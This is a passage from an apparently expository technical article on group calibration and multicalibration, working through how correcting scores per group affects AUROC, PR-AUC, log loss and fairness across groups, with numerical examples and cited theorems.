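The base model in the two-group example gives only two scores, so it ranks the 400 people in two tied blocks of 200. The correction splits each block by group. High scorers still rank above low scorers within each group, but B's low scorers (0.5) now rank above A's high scorers (0.4).

Each block contributes to average precision the precision reached so far times the recall that the block adds.

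| Ranking | Block added | People so far | Positives so far | Precision | Recall gained | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Both groups, 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 0.600 | 120/180 | 0.4000 |
| | Both groups, 0.3 | 400 | 180 | 0.450 | 60/180 | 0.1500 |
| Corrected | B, high (0.8) | 100 | 80 | 0.800 | 80/180 | 0.3556 |
| | B, low (0.5) | 200 | 130 | 0.650 | 50/180 | 0.1806 |
| | A, high (0.4) | 300 | 170 | 0.567 | 40/180 | 0.1259 |
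| | A, low (0.1) | 400 | 180 | 0.450 | 10/180 | 0.0250 |

The products add up to 0.550 for the base model and 0.687 after the correction.

For AUROC, the analyst counts pairs. The 180 positives and 220 negatives form 39,600 pairs. The base model gets 25,800 right, counting each tie as half, which is an AUROC of 0.652. Only three comparisons between cells change:

- B's high scorers used to tie with A's high scorers, which was worth 2,800 pairs. Ranking them above A's is worth 4,800.
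- B's low scorers used to tie with A's low scorers, for 2,500 pairs. They now rank above them, for 4,500.
- A's high scorers used to rank above B's low scorers, for 40 × 50 = 2,000 pairs. The reverse order gets 50 × 60 = 3,000 right.

Together these changes add 5,000 pairs. The total rises to 30,800 and the AUROC to 0.778.

### Why the true rate gives the best order

The argument behind the last of those comparisons also proves a general theorem. *Heterogeneous Calibration* (Durfee, Gupta and Basu, 2022) proves that no ranking based only on a model's original score and a person's group does better than sorting people by the true rate in their cell.

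For a cell $c$, let $p_1(c)$ be the share of all positives that fall in it and $p_0(c)$ the share of all negatives. Ranking cell $c$ above cell $d$ gets a share $p_1(c)\,p_0(d)$ of all pairs right, and the reverse order gets $p_1(d)\,p_0(c)$. A tie gives the average of the two, so it is never better than both. Cell $c$ should therefore go on top whenever

$$\frac{p_1(c)}{p_0(c)}>\frac{p_1(d)}{p_0(d)} .$$

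Each side is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the cell is among positives than among negatives. Sorting all cells by this ratio settles every pair of cells in the better way at once, so it gives the highest possible AUROC. If $q$ is the true rate in a cell and $\pi$ the overall base rate, the ratio equals

$$\frac{p_1(c)}{p_0(c)}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

The first factor rises with $q$ and the second is the same for every cell, so sorting cells by likelihood ratio gives the same order as sorting them by true rate. In the example, the ratios are 4.89, 1.22, 0.81 and 0.14, listed in the order of the corrected scores.

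Durfee and colleagues also prove the stronger result required for PR-AUC, that this ranking has the highest true positive rate at every false positive rate. If a team can tolerate 70 false alarms, the corrected ranking lets it select all of B, which contains 70 negatives and 130 positives. Under the base model, the team has to draw at random from the upper block. It can take seven-eighths of the block before reaching 70 negatives, which yields only 105 positives. In general, if a selection includes people from one cell while leaving out people from a cell with a higher rate, the team can exchange some of them to gain positives without changing the number of negatives. Such an exchange is impossible only when the selection takes the highest-rate cells first.

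The same result, turned round, means that the ranking has the lowest false positive rate at every level of recall. Precision at recall $r$ is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}},$$

which falls as the false positive rate rises. The ranking therefore has the highest precision at every recall, and so the highest PR-AUC. Durfee and colleagues leave the base rate out of their formula for precision, which makes it correct only when positives and negatives are equally common, but the argument works with either formula. *Density-Ratio Rescoring for Imbalanced Classification Using Raking Duals and Classifier Scores* (2026) uses the same step from ROC curves to precision. It requires one ROC curve to be at least as high as the other everywhere. A higher AUROC alone is not enough, because if the two curves cross, the model with the larger AUROC can have the smaller PR-AUC.

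The true cell rates also minimise log loss, so a team that knows them does not have to choose between its probability measures and its ranking measures. The ranking within each group does not suffer either, because the theorem applies to each group separately. If the true rates in a group do not rise steadily with the score, sorting by the true rates improves that group's ranking.

Ties are a technical exception to the theorem. The theorem lets a cut-off fall inside a cell and select a random part of it, whereas average precision usually adds a whole tied block at once. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) distinguishes this block convention from random ordering within ties. With random ordering, the example's PR-AUC would rise from 0.569 to 0.714 instead of from 0.550 to 0.687. The block convention penalises large ties, and occasionally the penalty is large enough that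 ordering cells by rate doesn't give the highest average precision. If a list starts with 100 certain positives, followed by a cell of 100 people with a rate of 51% and then a cell of 50 people with a rate of 50%, average precision is 0.887. Putting the smaller cell before the larger one raises it to 0.891. Models with finely graded scores have few large ties, so the exception should seldom matter for them.

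The assumptions are more restrictive. The team must know the exact rate in every cell, and it must know each person's group when it makes a prediction. The groups must not overlap, so a team that cares about both sex and age must treat each combination as its own group. Finer groups can raise the best attainable AUROC but never lower it, and if each person is a separate group, the theorem describes the perfect model. But Durfee and colleagues point out that each split leaves less data for estimating the rates.

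### Why a model that sees the group may still underuse it

The base model in the example ranks A's high scorers too high because it has no information about group membership. Durfee and colleagues argue that giving the model this information often would not solve the problem, because of overconfidence. A large neural network fits its training data much better than it predicts new cases, partly because it memorises some of the hard training cases. During training, the complex patterns it learns seem to separate positives from negatives so well that a simple fact, such as a difference in base rates between two groups, appears to add little.

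They illustrate this with a constructed example in which half of all cases are positive. On new data, the model's raw score averages 1 for positives and −1 for negatives, with a standard deviation of 2. On the training data, the two sets of scores overlap less. They then add a yes-or-no feature. 75% of people with the feature are positive, compared with 25% of people without it. The model adds a fixed weight to the score of everyone who has the feature. Training sets this weight at about 1.8, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83 on new data. A weight of about 3.6 would have given an AUROC of 0.85 and a lower log loss.

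Ordinary recalibration cannot recover the difference. Halving every score would make the probabilities roughly right, because the scores are about twice as extreme as new data justify. But it would also halve the weight on the feature, leaving people in the same order. Calibrating the two groups separately lets the team change the distance between their scores. A simple shift is enough here because the feature is unrelated to the score among people with the same outcome. When the feature and the score are related, each group needs its own curve.

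This account is an intuition supported by one constructed case, and it does not prove that networks in general underuse group differences. It suggests looking for gains in ranking in models that do much better on their training data than on new data, and in groups whose base rates differ a lot.

### Gains and losses across groups

A higher pooled AUROC can still leave some people worse off. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, split AUROC according to the groups of the positive and the negative being compared. The pooled value is the average of the parts, weighted by the share of pairs in each. For the two-group example, the split is as follows:

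| Pair compared | Share of pairs | Base model | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive in A, negative in A | 19% | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Positive in B, negative in B | 23% | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Positive in B, negative in A | 49% | 0.608 | 1 |
| Positive in A, negative in B | 9% | 0.757 | 0 |

The correction doesn't change any comparison within either group. It gets every comparison between B's positives and A's negatives right, but every comparison between A's positives and B's negatives wrong. The pooled figure improves because the correction improves more than five times as many pairs as it worsens.

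The split can also give one number per group, the chance that a random positive from that group ranks above a random negative from any group. This rises from 0.626 to 0.893 for B and falls from 0.718 to 0.477 for A, so a random positive from A now ranks below a random negative slightly more often than above one. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a single statistic per group that remains sensitive to comparisons across groups.

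Suppose an agency has 200 places on a support programme and fills them from the top of the list. Under the base model, it gives them to the high scorers of both groups and reaches 40 of A's 50 positives and 80 of B's 130. After the correction, it gives all 200 places to B and reaches 130 people who need the programme instead of 120, but none of them is in A.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the agency owes each group, which can't be determined from any ranking measure. If the agency wants to help as many people in need as possible, the corrected list is better. If it reserves 100 places for each group, it selects the same people with either model because the order within each group is the same, so the gain in AUROC has no practical effect.

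The example is extreme because the two groups' corrected scores do not overlap at all, but real scores show the same pattern. Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data to separate defendants who did not reoffend within two years from those who reoffended violently. Its scores were well calibrated for black and white defendants, and its AUROC was slightly higher among black defendants (0.737) than white ones (0.701). Yet black non-reoffenders got a more favourable score than white reoffenders in only 60.4% of pairs, compared with 81.3% for white non-reoffenders and black reoffenders. An algorithm that optimised the ranking directly, followed by Platt scaling, produced about the same gap.

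Such a gap does not show that the calibration is faulty. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) shows that two groups with different base rates must also have different true and false positive rates if the distributions of their calibrated risks differ in a particular way. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) proposes adjusting the order across groups to reduce the gap. By the theorem of Durfee and colleagues, a team that already ranks people by the exact cell rates cannot gain pooled AUROC from such an adjustment, and will usually lose some.

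### How PR-AUC weights the groups

McDermott and colleagues write PR-AUC as the average of the precision at each positive case's score, so an analyst can split it by group to see whose positives account for a change. In the example, the whole gain in pooled PR-AUC comes from group B. The mean precision at the scores of B's positives rises from 0.542 to 0.742, while the mean at the scores of A's positives falls from 0.570 to 0.543.

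McDermott and colleagues study the smallest possible improvement to a model, which is correcting one mistake. They define a mistake as a negative case ranked directly above a positive one, and correct it by swapping the two. Each swap puts one more positive-negative pair in the right order, so AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the swap happens. The gain in PR-AUC depends on the position. If the positive is in place $n$ and is the $k$-th positive from the top, the swap raises the precision at its score from $k/n$ to $k/(n-1)$. Precision rises from 0.67 to 1 when the second positive moves from third place to second, but by only 0.002 when the 21st positive moves from place 101 to 100.

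According to their theorem, a correction higher up the list always raises PR-AUC more. This is slightly too strong, because the gain also depends on $k$. In a list that has, from the top, nine negatives, ten positives, one negative and one positive, swapping places 20 and 21 raises precision at the affected positive by 0.026, while swapping places 9 and 10 raises it by only 0.011. This can happen only if the top of the list is badly ranked. The theorem's conclusion holds where precision falls steadily down the list, as it does when people are ranked by their true rates.

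If scores are calibrated within a group whose base rate is $\pi_0$, at most a share $\pi_0/\tau$ of the group can score above $\tau$. With a base rate of 1%, for example, no more than 2% of the group can score above 0.5, since otherwise more than 1% would turn out positive. As the base rate approaches zero, so does the share of the group in the upper part of the list, where corrections raise PR-AUC most. McDermott and colleagues conclude that, with a probability approaching 1, the single correction that raises PR-AUC most will then involve only members of the other group.

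This theorem assumes that the model is calibrated for the low-prevalence group, which is what group calibration aims for. A team that enforces group calibration and then uses pooled PR-AUC to choose between models therefore comes closer to the conditions under which PR-AUC gives that group little weight. McDermott and colleagues consider the assumption restrictive and leave open what their results imply for recalibrating models selected by PR-AUC.

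The theorem describes a limit and does not establish how low a base rate must be for the effect to matter. In the two-group example, the effect is already clear at base rates of 25% and 65%. Suppose that, after the correction, a new feature improves the model within one group by swapping five positives in the low-scoring cell with five negatives in the high-scoring cell. In either group, this ranks 500 more pairs correctly and raises pooled AUROC by 0.013. Pooled PR-AUC rises by 0.028 if the improvement is in B but by only 0.007 if it is in A, so a team choosing by PR-AUC would prefer the improvement in B.

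### Tests on synthetic and real data

McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and an initial AUROC of about 0.85, then improved the ranking step by step. In one version, they corrected 50 mistakes. The group with the higher base rate gained far more when they targeted PR-AUC, while the two groups improved about equally when they targeted AUROC. This is weak evidence because, to target PR-AUC, they always corrected the highest-ranked mistake instead of measuring which correction would raise PR-AUC most. They therefore assumed the theorem that the simulation was meant to illustrate.

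Another version is more informative because a shuffle could help one group and harm the other. At each of 25 steps, the simulation shuffled people by up to three places in several random ways and kept the shuffle with the best value of the chosen measure. Selecting by AUROC improved both groups, but selecting by PR-AUC lowered the AUROC of the low-prevalence group. However, each group had only 100 people, so the group with a 1% base rate had about one positive case, and its AUROC depended on where that person ranked. The averages over 20 simulated datasets are therefore more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

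The tests on real data used four public datasets, covering income, reoffending, bar exams and intensive care, each split once by sex and once by race. McDermott and colleagues trained many boosted-tree models on each dataset, weighting the groups differently to produce models that favoured one or the other. They then tested whether models with a high overall PR-AUC tended to have a larger AUROC advantage for the high-prevalence group, and whether this tendency was stronger than it was for models with a high overall AUROC.

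The results were mixed when the groups had similar base rates, but when the rates differed more, PR-AUC was more strongly associated than AUROC with an advantage for the high-prevalence group. Across the eight combinations of dataset and attribute, the size of this effect had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the difference in prevalence. However, these are only eight points from four datasets, and the base rates were much closer together than the fivefold ratio in the simulations. The evidence supports the predicted direction, but a team with moderately different groups can learn little from it about how much harm to expect.

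Papers from 2026 that still prefer precision and recall do so because outcomes are rare, and they do not address differences between groups. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats the common argument that AUROC can mislead when positives are rare, because many false positives may still be a small share of all negatives. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), which studies screening for a rare heart condition, chooses average precision because it is sensitive to the top of the ranked list, where a screening tool operates.

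That second reason is compatible with the theorem because both rely on the same property. McDermott and colleagues recommend PR-AUC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when a laboratory selects a few molecules for costly trials. They recommend AUROC when missed cases are the main danger or when several groups must share a scarce resource. In their view, the rarity of positive cases alone does not justify choosing PR-AUC. Van Calster and colleagues are more critical of PR-AUC, objecting that it has no clear interpretation and mixes ranking quality with prevalence.

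### Reading pooled and per-group values together

Looking at each group is still necessary with AUROC in place of PR-AUC, because pooled AUROC can also rise while the ranking within every group gets worse. This can happen with the crude method of giving everyone their group's base rate, since all members of a group then get the same score.

| Score given to each person | PR-AUC, pooled | PR-AUC, A | PR-AUC, B | AUROC, pooled | AUROC, A | AUROC, B |
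|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's score | 0.550 | 0.370 | 0.742 | 0.652 | 0.700 | 0.665 |
| True rate in the cell | 0.687 | 0.370 | 0.742 | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.665 |
| Base rate of the group | 0.594 | 0.250 | 0.650 | 0.702 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Both methods achieve group calibration and raise the pooled measures, so both look like improvements over the base model in the pooled columns. The per-group columns show that cell-by-cell correction preserves the ranking within A, while the crude method destroys it. They don't show the benefit of cell-by-cell correction, which lies entirely in comparisons between groups, so a team needs both sets of values.

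Per-group PR-AUC is useful for comparing models within a group, but not for comparing groups. The base model's AUROC is higher in A, but its PR-AUC is twice as high in B because a random ranking already scores 0.65 in B and only 0.25 in A. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) isolates this effect with two datasets that have the same score distributions for positives and for negatives, but prevalences of 50% and 1%. Their ROC curves are identical, but their average precision differs.

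*Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (2023) therefore argues that analysts should sample the same proportion of positives in each group before comparing average precision. If an analyst sampled fewer of B's positives, so that they made up 25% of the group as in A, B's PR-AUC would fall from 0.742 to about 0.353. That is slightly below A's 0.370, so PR-AUC would rank the two groups in the same order as AUROC. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing subgroups, instead offers the area under the precision-recall-gain curve, which rescales precision and recall to account for the base rate.

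When a group has only a handful of positives, an unchanged PR-AUC may mean that the correction did no harm, or that there was too little data to detect any. *KAISEN* (2026), which studies the reliability of fairness audits for clinical models, warns that an audit's output looks the same in both cases. This problem most affects low-prevalence groups, which have few positives even when they have many members.

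## How enforcing group calibration can lower performance

A team that knows the true rate in every cell cannot worsen its log loss by correcting the scores, and apart from ties it cannot worsen its ranking. In practice, teams have to estimate the rates from past cases. They may also merge people into broad score ranges to get enough cases, or have to meet further requirements, such as equal error rates across groups. Any of these can make the corrected model worse than the base model.

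### Too few cases in a cell

Suppose everyone in a cell has a true risk of $p$, and the base model's score is off by $d$. The team replaces the score with the rate it observed among $n$ past cases from that cell. The observed rate also misses $p$, by chance, with an average squared error of $p(1-p)/n$. For small errors, a score that misses $p$ by $x$ adds about $x^2/(2p(1-p))$ to the expected log loss. The correction therefore removes one error and introduces another:

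$$\text{saving}\approx\frac{d^2}{2p(1-p)},\qquad \text{cost}\approx\frac{p(1-p)/n}{2p(1-p)}=\frac{1}{2n}.$$

The reduction in loss exceeds the increase when $d>\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, the standard error of the observed rate. The Brier score has the same threshold, because its reduction is $d^2$ and its increase is $p(1-p)/n$.

| Past cases in the cell | Break-even error at a 30% rate | Break-even error at a 5% rate |
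|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

In the two-group example, the scores were off by 0.2, so about six cases per cell would have been enough to keep the correction from worsening the Brier score. The correction is more likely to do harm when the model is already nearly calibrated or the group is small. If a group makes up 1% of 10,000 past cases and the team divides it into five score ranges, each cell has 20 cases. At a 30% outcome rate, the correction improves the Brier score only if the scores are off by more than 10 percentage points.

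The log loss added by estimation error also accumulates over cells. A cell with $n_c$ of the $N$ past cases has weight $n_c/N$ in the overall loss, so $K$ cells together add about $K/(2N)$, however unevenly the cases are spread. For example, a model might have ten groups with ten score ranges each, 5,000 past cases, and scores that are all off by 5 points around a rate of 30%. Correcting the scores removes 0.006 of log loss, but estimation error adds 0.010, so the model gets worse. With 50,000 cases, estimation error adds only 0.001, and the correction improves the model.

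The team does not know $d$. It sees only the gap between the score and the observed rate. Chance inflates the square of this gap to $d^2+p(1-p)/n$ on average, which at the break-even point is twice the squared standard error. A reasonable rule is therefore to correct a cell only if the observed gap exceeds about 1.4 standard errors, though roughly one in six perfectly calibrated cells will exceed this threshold by chance. Moving the score only part of the way is safer. At the break-even point, moving it halfway to the observed rate halves the expected squared error, while a full correction leaves it unchanged.

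The approximation for log loss can fail completely when outcomes are rare. If the true rate is 1% and a cell has 100 past cases, there is a 37% chance that none of them is positive. Setting the cell's score to 0 then makes the log loss infinite once a positive case appears. Adding one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each cell's count prevents this. With no positives among 100 cases, the score becomes 1/102, which is very close to the true 1%.

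All these figures apply only if the past cases were not used to train the base model, since a model's errors on its own training data are misleadingly small. But setting cases aside leaves the base model with less data to learn from.

### How much data many groups require

A team can count the cases in each cell when there are two groups, but it needs a theorem when there are thousands of overlapping ones. Several theorems from 2026 give the amount of data multicalibration needs in the worst case. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), reaching an expected calibration error of ε takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ cases for multicalibration and $1/\varepsilon^2$ for ordinary calibration, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.01, and leaving out constants, that is a million cases compared with 10,000.

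In the hard case behind the lower bound, risk rises in about $1/\varepsilon$ steps along a single ordered feature. The groups are chosen so that a predictor can be calibrated on all of them only if it gets nearly every step right. Estimating one step's rate to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases, so estimating all of them takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$. The collection of groups does not have to be large, but it must grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If the number of groups is fixed, the extra factor of $1/\varepsilon$ disappears. Any $k$ groups divide the population into at most $2^k$ patterns of membership, and predicting the average outcome for each pattern needs only on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases.

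Calibrated multiaccuracy is a weaker condition than multicalibration and can take less data to meet. It requires calibration in the whole population and the right average prediction in each group, but not calibration at every score within a group. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) shows that meeting it takes on the order of $\log|G|/\varepsilon^2+1/\varepsilon^{5/2}$ cases, where $|G|$ is the number of groups. For multicalibration, the second term is $1/\varepsilon^3$ instead. Multiplying the number of groups by 1,000 adds only about 7 to $\log|G|$.

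The lower rate requires a randomised predictor, so the same patient could get a different score if the hospital ran the model twice. For predictors that always give the same answer, the second term becomes $(\log|G|)^{1/3}/\varepsilon^{8/3}$. Multicalibration's rate does not get worse for such predictors.

| Requirement | Cases needed, apart from constants and logarithms | Increase when ε is halved |
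|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration, or calibration in a fixed number of groups | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised | $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ | 5.7 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed answers | $\varepsilon^{-8/3}$ | 6.3 times |
| Multicalibration | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 8 times |
| Multicalibration by HKRR | $\varepsilon^{-7}$ | 128 times |

The rates for multicalibration assume that the algorithm can go through the groups one by one, which is impossible for a collection such as all small decision trees over the patients' features. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies algorithms that can access the groups only through a standard learning routine, which returns the group that best fits a set of weighted cases. These algorithms need about $d/\varepsilon^3$ cases to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, where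 $d$ (here the VC dimension) measures how rich the collection is. An algorithm with unlimited computing power needs about $1/\varepsilon^3+d/\varepsilon^2$. If $d$ is $1/\varepsilon^2$, the first number is larger by a factor of about $1/\varepsilon$, which is 100 for an error of 0.01.

Okoroafor proves that checking whether a model needs correcting can be harder than correcting it. For some collections of groups, an algorithm can efficiently learn a multicalibrated predictor, but estimating an existing predictor's multicalibration error, even to within a constant factor, is computationally intractable under standard assumptions.

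These rates describe the worst case, and real data are usually easier. They also concern calibration error rather than log loss, and a model can improve on either measure while getting worse on the other. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* weights each group's error by the group's share of the population, so large errors in a small group add little to the total, as with the overall Brier score. Ordinary calibration needs so little data because even a useless model that predicts the average rate for everyone can achieve it.

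### Scores that become too coarse

The same shortcut works within groups. In the two-group example, giving everyone their group's base rate resulted in a log loss of 0.605 instead of 0.548 and an average precision of 0.594 instead of 0.687. Performance was worse because the method discarded the difference between high and low scorers in each group, not because the estimates were wrong.

*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) separates the two kinds of damage by splitting the squared distance between the new scores and the true rate at each original score into a calibration part and a sharpness part. The sharpness part is the refinement lost by merging people with different true rates, and it equals the variance of those rates among people who now share a score. In group A the true rates are 0.4 and 0.1, each 0.15 from the average, so merging them adds 0.15²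 = 0.0225 to the Brier score. Group B loses the same amount. This loss accounts for the whole difference between the crude method's Brier score of 0.2075 and the cell-by-cell correction's 0.185.

Most real methods are less drastic. A common one, histogram binning, sorts cases by score, cuts the list into $B$ bins of equal size, and gives everyone in a bin the bin's observed rate. Fewer bins lose more refinement, and more bins leave fewer cases for estimating each rate. The balance is easy to work out if true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each bin then covers a range of $1/B$, within which the rates have a variance of $1/(12B^2)$. Estimating the rates from $n$ cases in total adds about $B/(6n)$, since $p(1-p)$ averages 1/6. Together,

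$$\text{added Brier score}\approx\frac{1}{12B^2}+\frac{B}{6n},$$

which is lowest at $B=n^{1/3}$. With 1,000 cases, ten bins add 0.0025 to the Brier score, two bins add 0.021, and a hundred bins add 0.017. Sun and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same form, apart from logarithmic factors, for any model whose true rates rise with the score, though not too abruptly. Their best number of bins also grows as $n^{1/3}$.

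If the base model was already calibrated, this added Brier score brings no benefit. The increase is larger when each group is binned separately. Dividing the 1,000 cases among ten groups leaves 100 for each, so the best number of bins is about five per group, and the added Brier score rises from 0.0025 to about 0.012. Groupwise binning is worthwhile only if correcting miscalibration lowers the Brier score by more than that. It would have in the two-group example, where miscalibration added 0.04 to the Brier score.

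Binning can hurt rankings because everyone in a bin gets the same score. The damage can be severe when the outcome is rare and the model is good at picking out a few very risky people. For example, suppose a group of 10,000 people has 100 positives. The model gives the top 100 people a score of 0.5, and 50 of them are positive. It gives the next 900 a score of 0.033, with 30 positives, and the remaining 9,000 a score of 0.0022, with 20. These scores are calibrated. Ten equal-sized bins would give the top 1,000 people the same score of 0.08, which is also calibrated.

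| Measure | Original scores | Ten equal bins |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.0343 | 0.0421 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.854 |
| PR-AUC (average precision) | 0.276 | 0.066 |

The bin merges only a tenth of the population, so AUROC hardly changes. But that tenth includes the highest-ranked cases, so PR-AUC falls by three-quarters. The width of this one bin causes the drop, though a team might mistake it for a conflict between calibration and PR-AUC.

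The team can restore PR-AUC to 0.276 by keeping the original scores and using them to order people within each bin. This doesn't improve log loss, which needs a finer correction. Platt scaling avoids ties by fitting a smooth curve for each group, but it assumes the curve's shape. Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular shape, but in a small group many observed rates are out of order by chance, and each reversal creates a tie.

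### Shifts near 0 and 1

Another way to avoid ties is to shift every score in a bin by the same amount, as HKRR does, which preserves the differences between those scores. This keeps the Brier score from getting worse, but it can push low scores to zero, making log loss infinite.

Suppose half the people in a bin have a score of 0.02 and a true rate of 1%, and the other half have a score of 0.08 and a true rate of 5%. The scores are 0.02 too high on average, so the team subtracts 0.02 from every score.

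Software usually avoids an infinite log loss by replacing a predicted probability of 0 with a tiny positive number, so the size of the loss depends on the number chosen.

| Correction | New scores | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 and 0.08 | 0.0292 | 0.132 |
| Subtract 0.02 | 0 and 0.06 | 0.0288 | infinite |
| Subtract 0.02, with a minimum of $10^{-15}$ | $10^{-15}$ and 0.06 | 0.0288 | 0.272 |
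| Subtract 0.02, with a minimum of 0.001 | 0.001 and 0.06 | 0.0288 | 0.135 |
| Shift the log-odds | 0.012 and 0.048 | 0.0287 | 0.127 |

Even with a minimum of 0.001, the shift slightly raises log loss. Shifting the log-odds instead lowers both measures. Theorists often avoid the problem by assumption. For example, Verma and colleagues cap log loss at a fixed maximum so that their results apply to it. Such a cap is harmless in a proof, but a team that reports log loss should check which cap its software uses.

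Shifting neighbouring bins separately can also reverse the order of people within a group. If scores between 0 and 0.1 go up by 0.03 and scores between 0.1 and 0.2 go down by 0.03, a person at 0.09 moves to 0.12 and a person at 0.11 moves to 0.08. Some reordering may be justified when the bins' average errors really differ that much, but people close to the boundary probably do not differ in the way the shifts imply. A correction that changes gradually with the score causes fewer reversals.

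### Calibration together with equal error rates

Group calibration's reputation for lowering performance comes partly from theorems about a stricter requirement. Kleinberg and colleagues consider three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups, and people who turn out positive also have the same average score in both groups. They prove that a risk score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

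The reason fits in two lines. Let $R$ be a calibrated score in a group with base rate μ. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R\mid Y=0]}_{\text{average score of negatives}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R(1-R)]}{1-\mu},\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[1-R\mid Y=1]}_{\text{average shortfall of positives}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R(1-R)]}{\mu}.$$

Calibration fixes the ratio of the generalised false positive rate to the generalised false negative rate at μ/(1 − μ), where μ is the group's base rate. Groups with different base rates therefore have different ratios, and both error rates can match across groups only if they are all zero. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recovers this result from a more general one. It also shows that the conflict remains if a score must correspond to the same rate of positive outcomes in both groups but does not have to equal that rate.

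Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a related result for yes-or-no decisions. Let PPV be the share of people labelled high risk who turn out positive, and FPR and FNR the ordinary false positive and false negative rates. With a base rate of $p$,

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have to be 63% higher among black defendants.

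Calibrated scores can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates across groups, because calibration does not require equal PPVs. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows exactly which decisions a single threshold on calibrated scores can produce. In each group, the positive rate must be at least as high as the threshold among people above it, and lower than the threshold among people below it. For example, suppose scores are calibrated in two groups. The first has a base rate of 50%, and half its members score 0.8 and half score 0.2. The second has a base rate of 20%, and 32% of its members score 0.5 and the rest score 0.059. With a threshold of 0.4, both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%.

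Requiring equal PPVs is a further constraint. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) presents a selection method that equalizes PPVs across groups, along with the positive rates among people not selected. The method requires group-calibrated scores as input. If those scores are off by at most ε, the differences between groups in these rates stay below 2ε.

What if a team wants to keep its scores calibrated and equalise just one of the generalised error rates? Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, show that this is sometimes possible, but only by making the predictions for one group worse. Their method picks members of the group with the lower error rate at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. If $g_1$ is the higher error rate, $g_2$ the lower one, and $g_2^{0}$ the rate that the second group would have if everyone in it got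 the base rate, the share of people to pick is

$$\alpha=\frac{g_1-g_2}{g_2^{0}-g_2}.$$

Suppose two groups are the same size and all scores are calibrated. In group C, a quarter of the people have a score of 0.9 and the rest have 0.1. In group D, half have 0.9 and half have 0.1. The base rates are therefore 30% in C and 50% in D, and the generalised false negative rates are 0.30 and 0.18. If everyone in D got a score of 0.5, D's false negative rate would be 0.50. Raising it from 0.18 to match C's 0.30 therefore means giving 0.5 to a randomly chosen fraction α = 0.12/0.32, or 37.5%, of D's members in place of their individual scores.

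The team could also equalise the rates by giving up calibration, for example by moving C's scores to 0.97 and 0.13 and D's to 0.83 and 0.13.

| Scores | False negative rate, C | False negative rate, D | Log loss, C | Log loss, D | Log loss, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Equal rates, not calibrated | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.342 | 0.337 | 0.339 |
| Equal rates and calibrated | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.463 | 0.394 |

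Requiring calibration alone does not lower performance here. Requiring equal false negative rates alone lowers it by 0.014, and requiring both lowers it by 0.069. The combined drop is larger because calibration rules out the small adjustments in the second row, so the only option left is to discard information. D's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.84, and C gains nothing. The generalised false positive rates also become less equal, as D's rises from 0.18 to 0.30 while C's stays at 0.13.

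Pleiss and colleagues argue that no other method could do better unless someone finds a more accurate calibrated model for the group with the higher error rate. Calibration and the base rate tie the two error rates together, so setting one determines the other. A different method might distribute the errors more fairly within the group, but the group's total would be the same. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) replaces the lottery with a separate limit for each group on how much information the decision-maker collects about its members. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, covers the lottery as implemented in the toolkit AIF360 and notes that it lowers performance for one group.

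Often the combination is impossible. It requires the higher of the two groups' error rates to be no higher than the rate the other group would have if everyone in it were given its base rate as their score. Groups A and B don't meet this condition, even after the cell-by-cell correction. The generalised false negative rate is 0.66 in A, but giving everyone in B a score of 65%, B's base rate, would raise B's rate only to 0.35.

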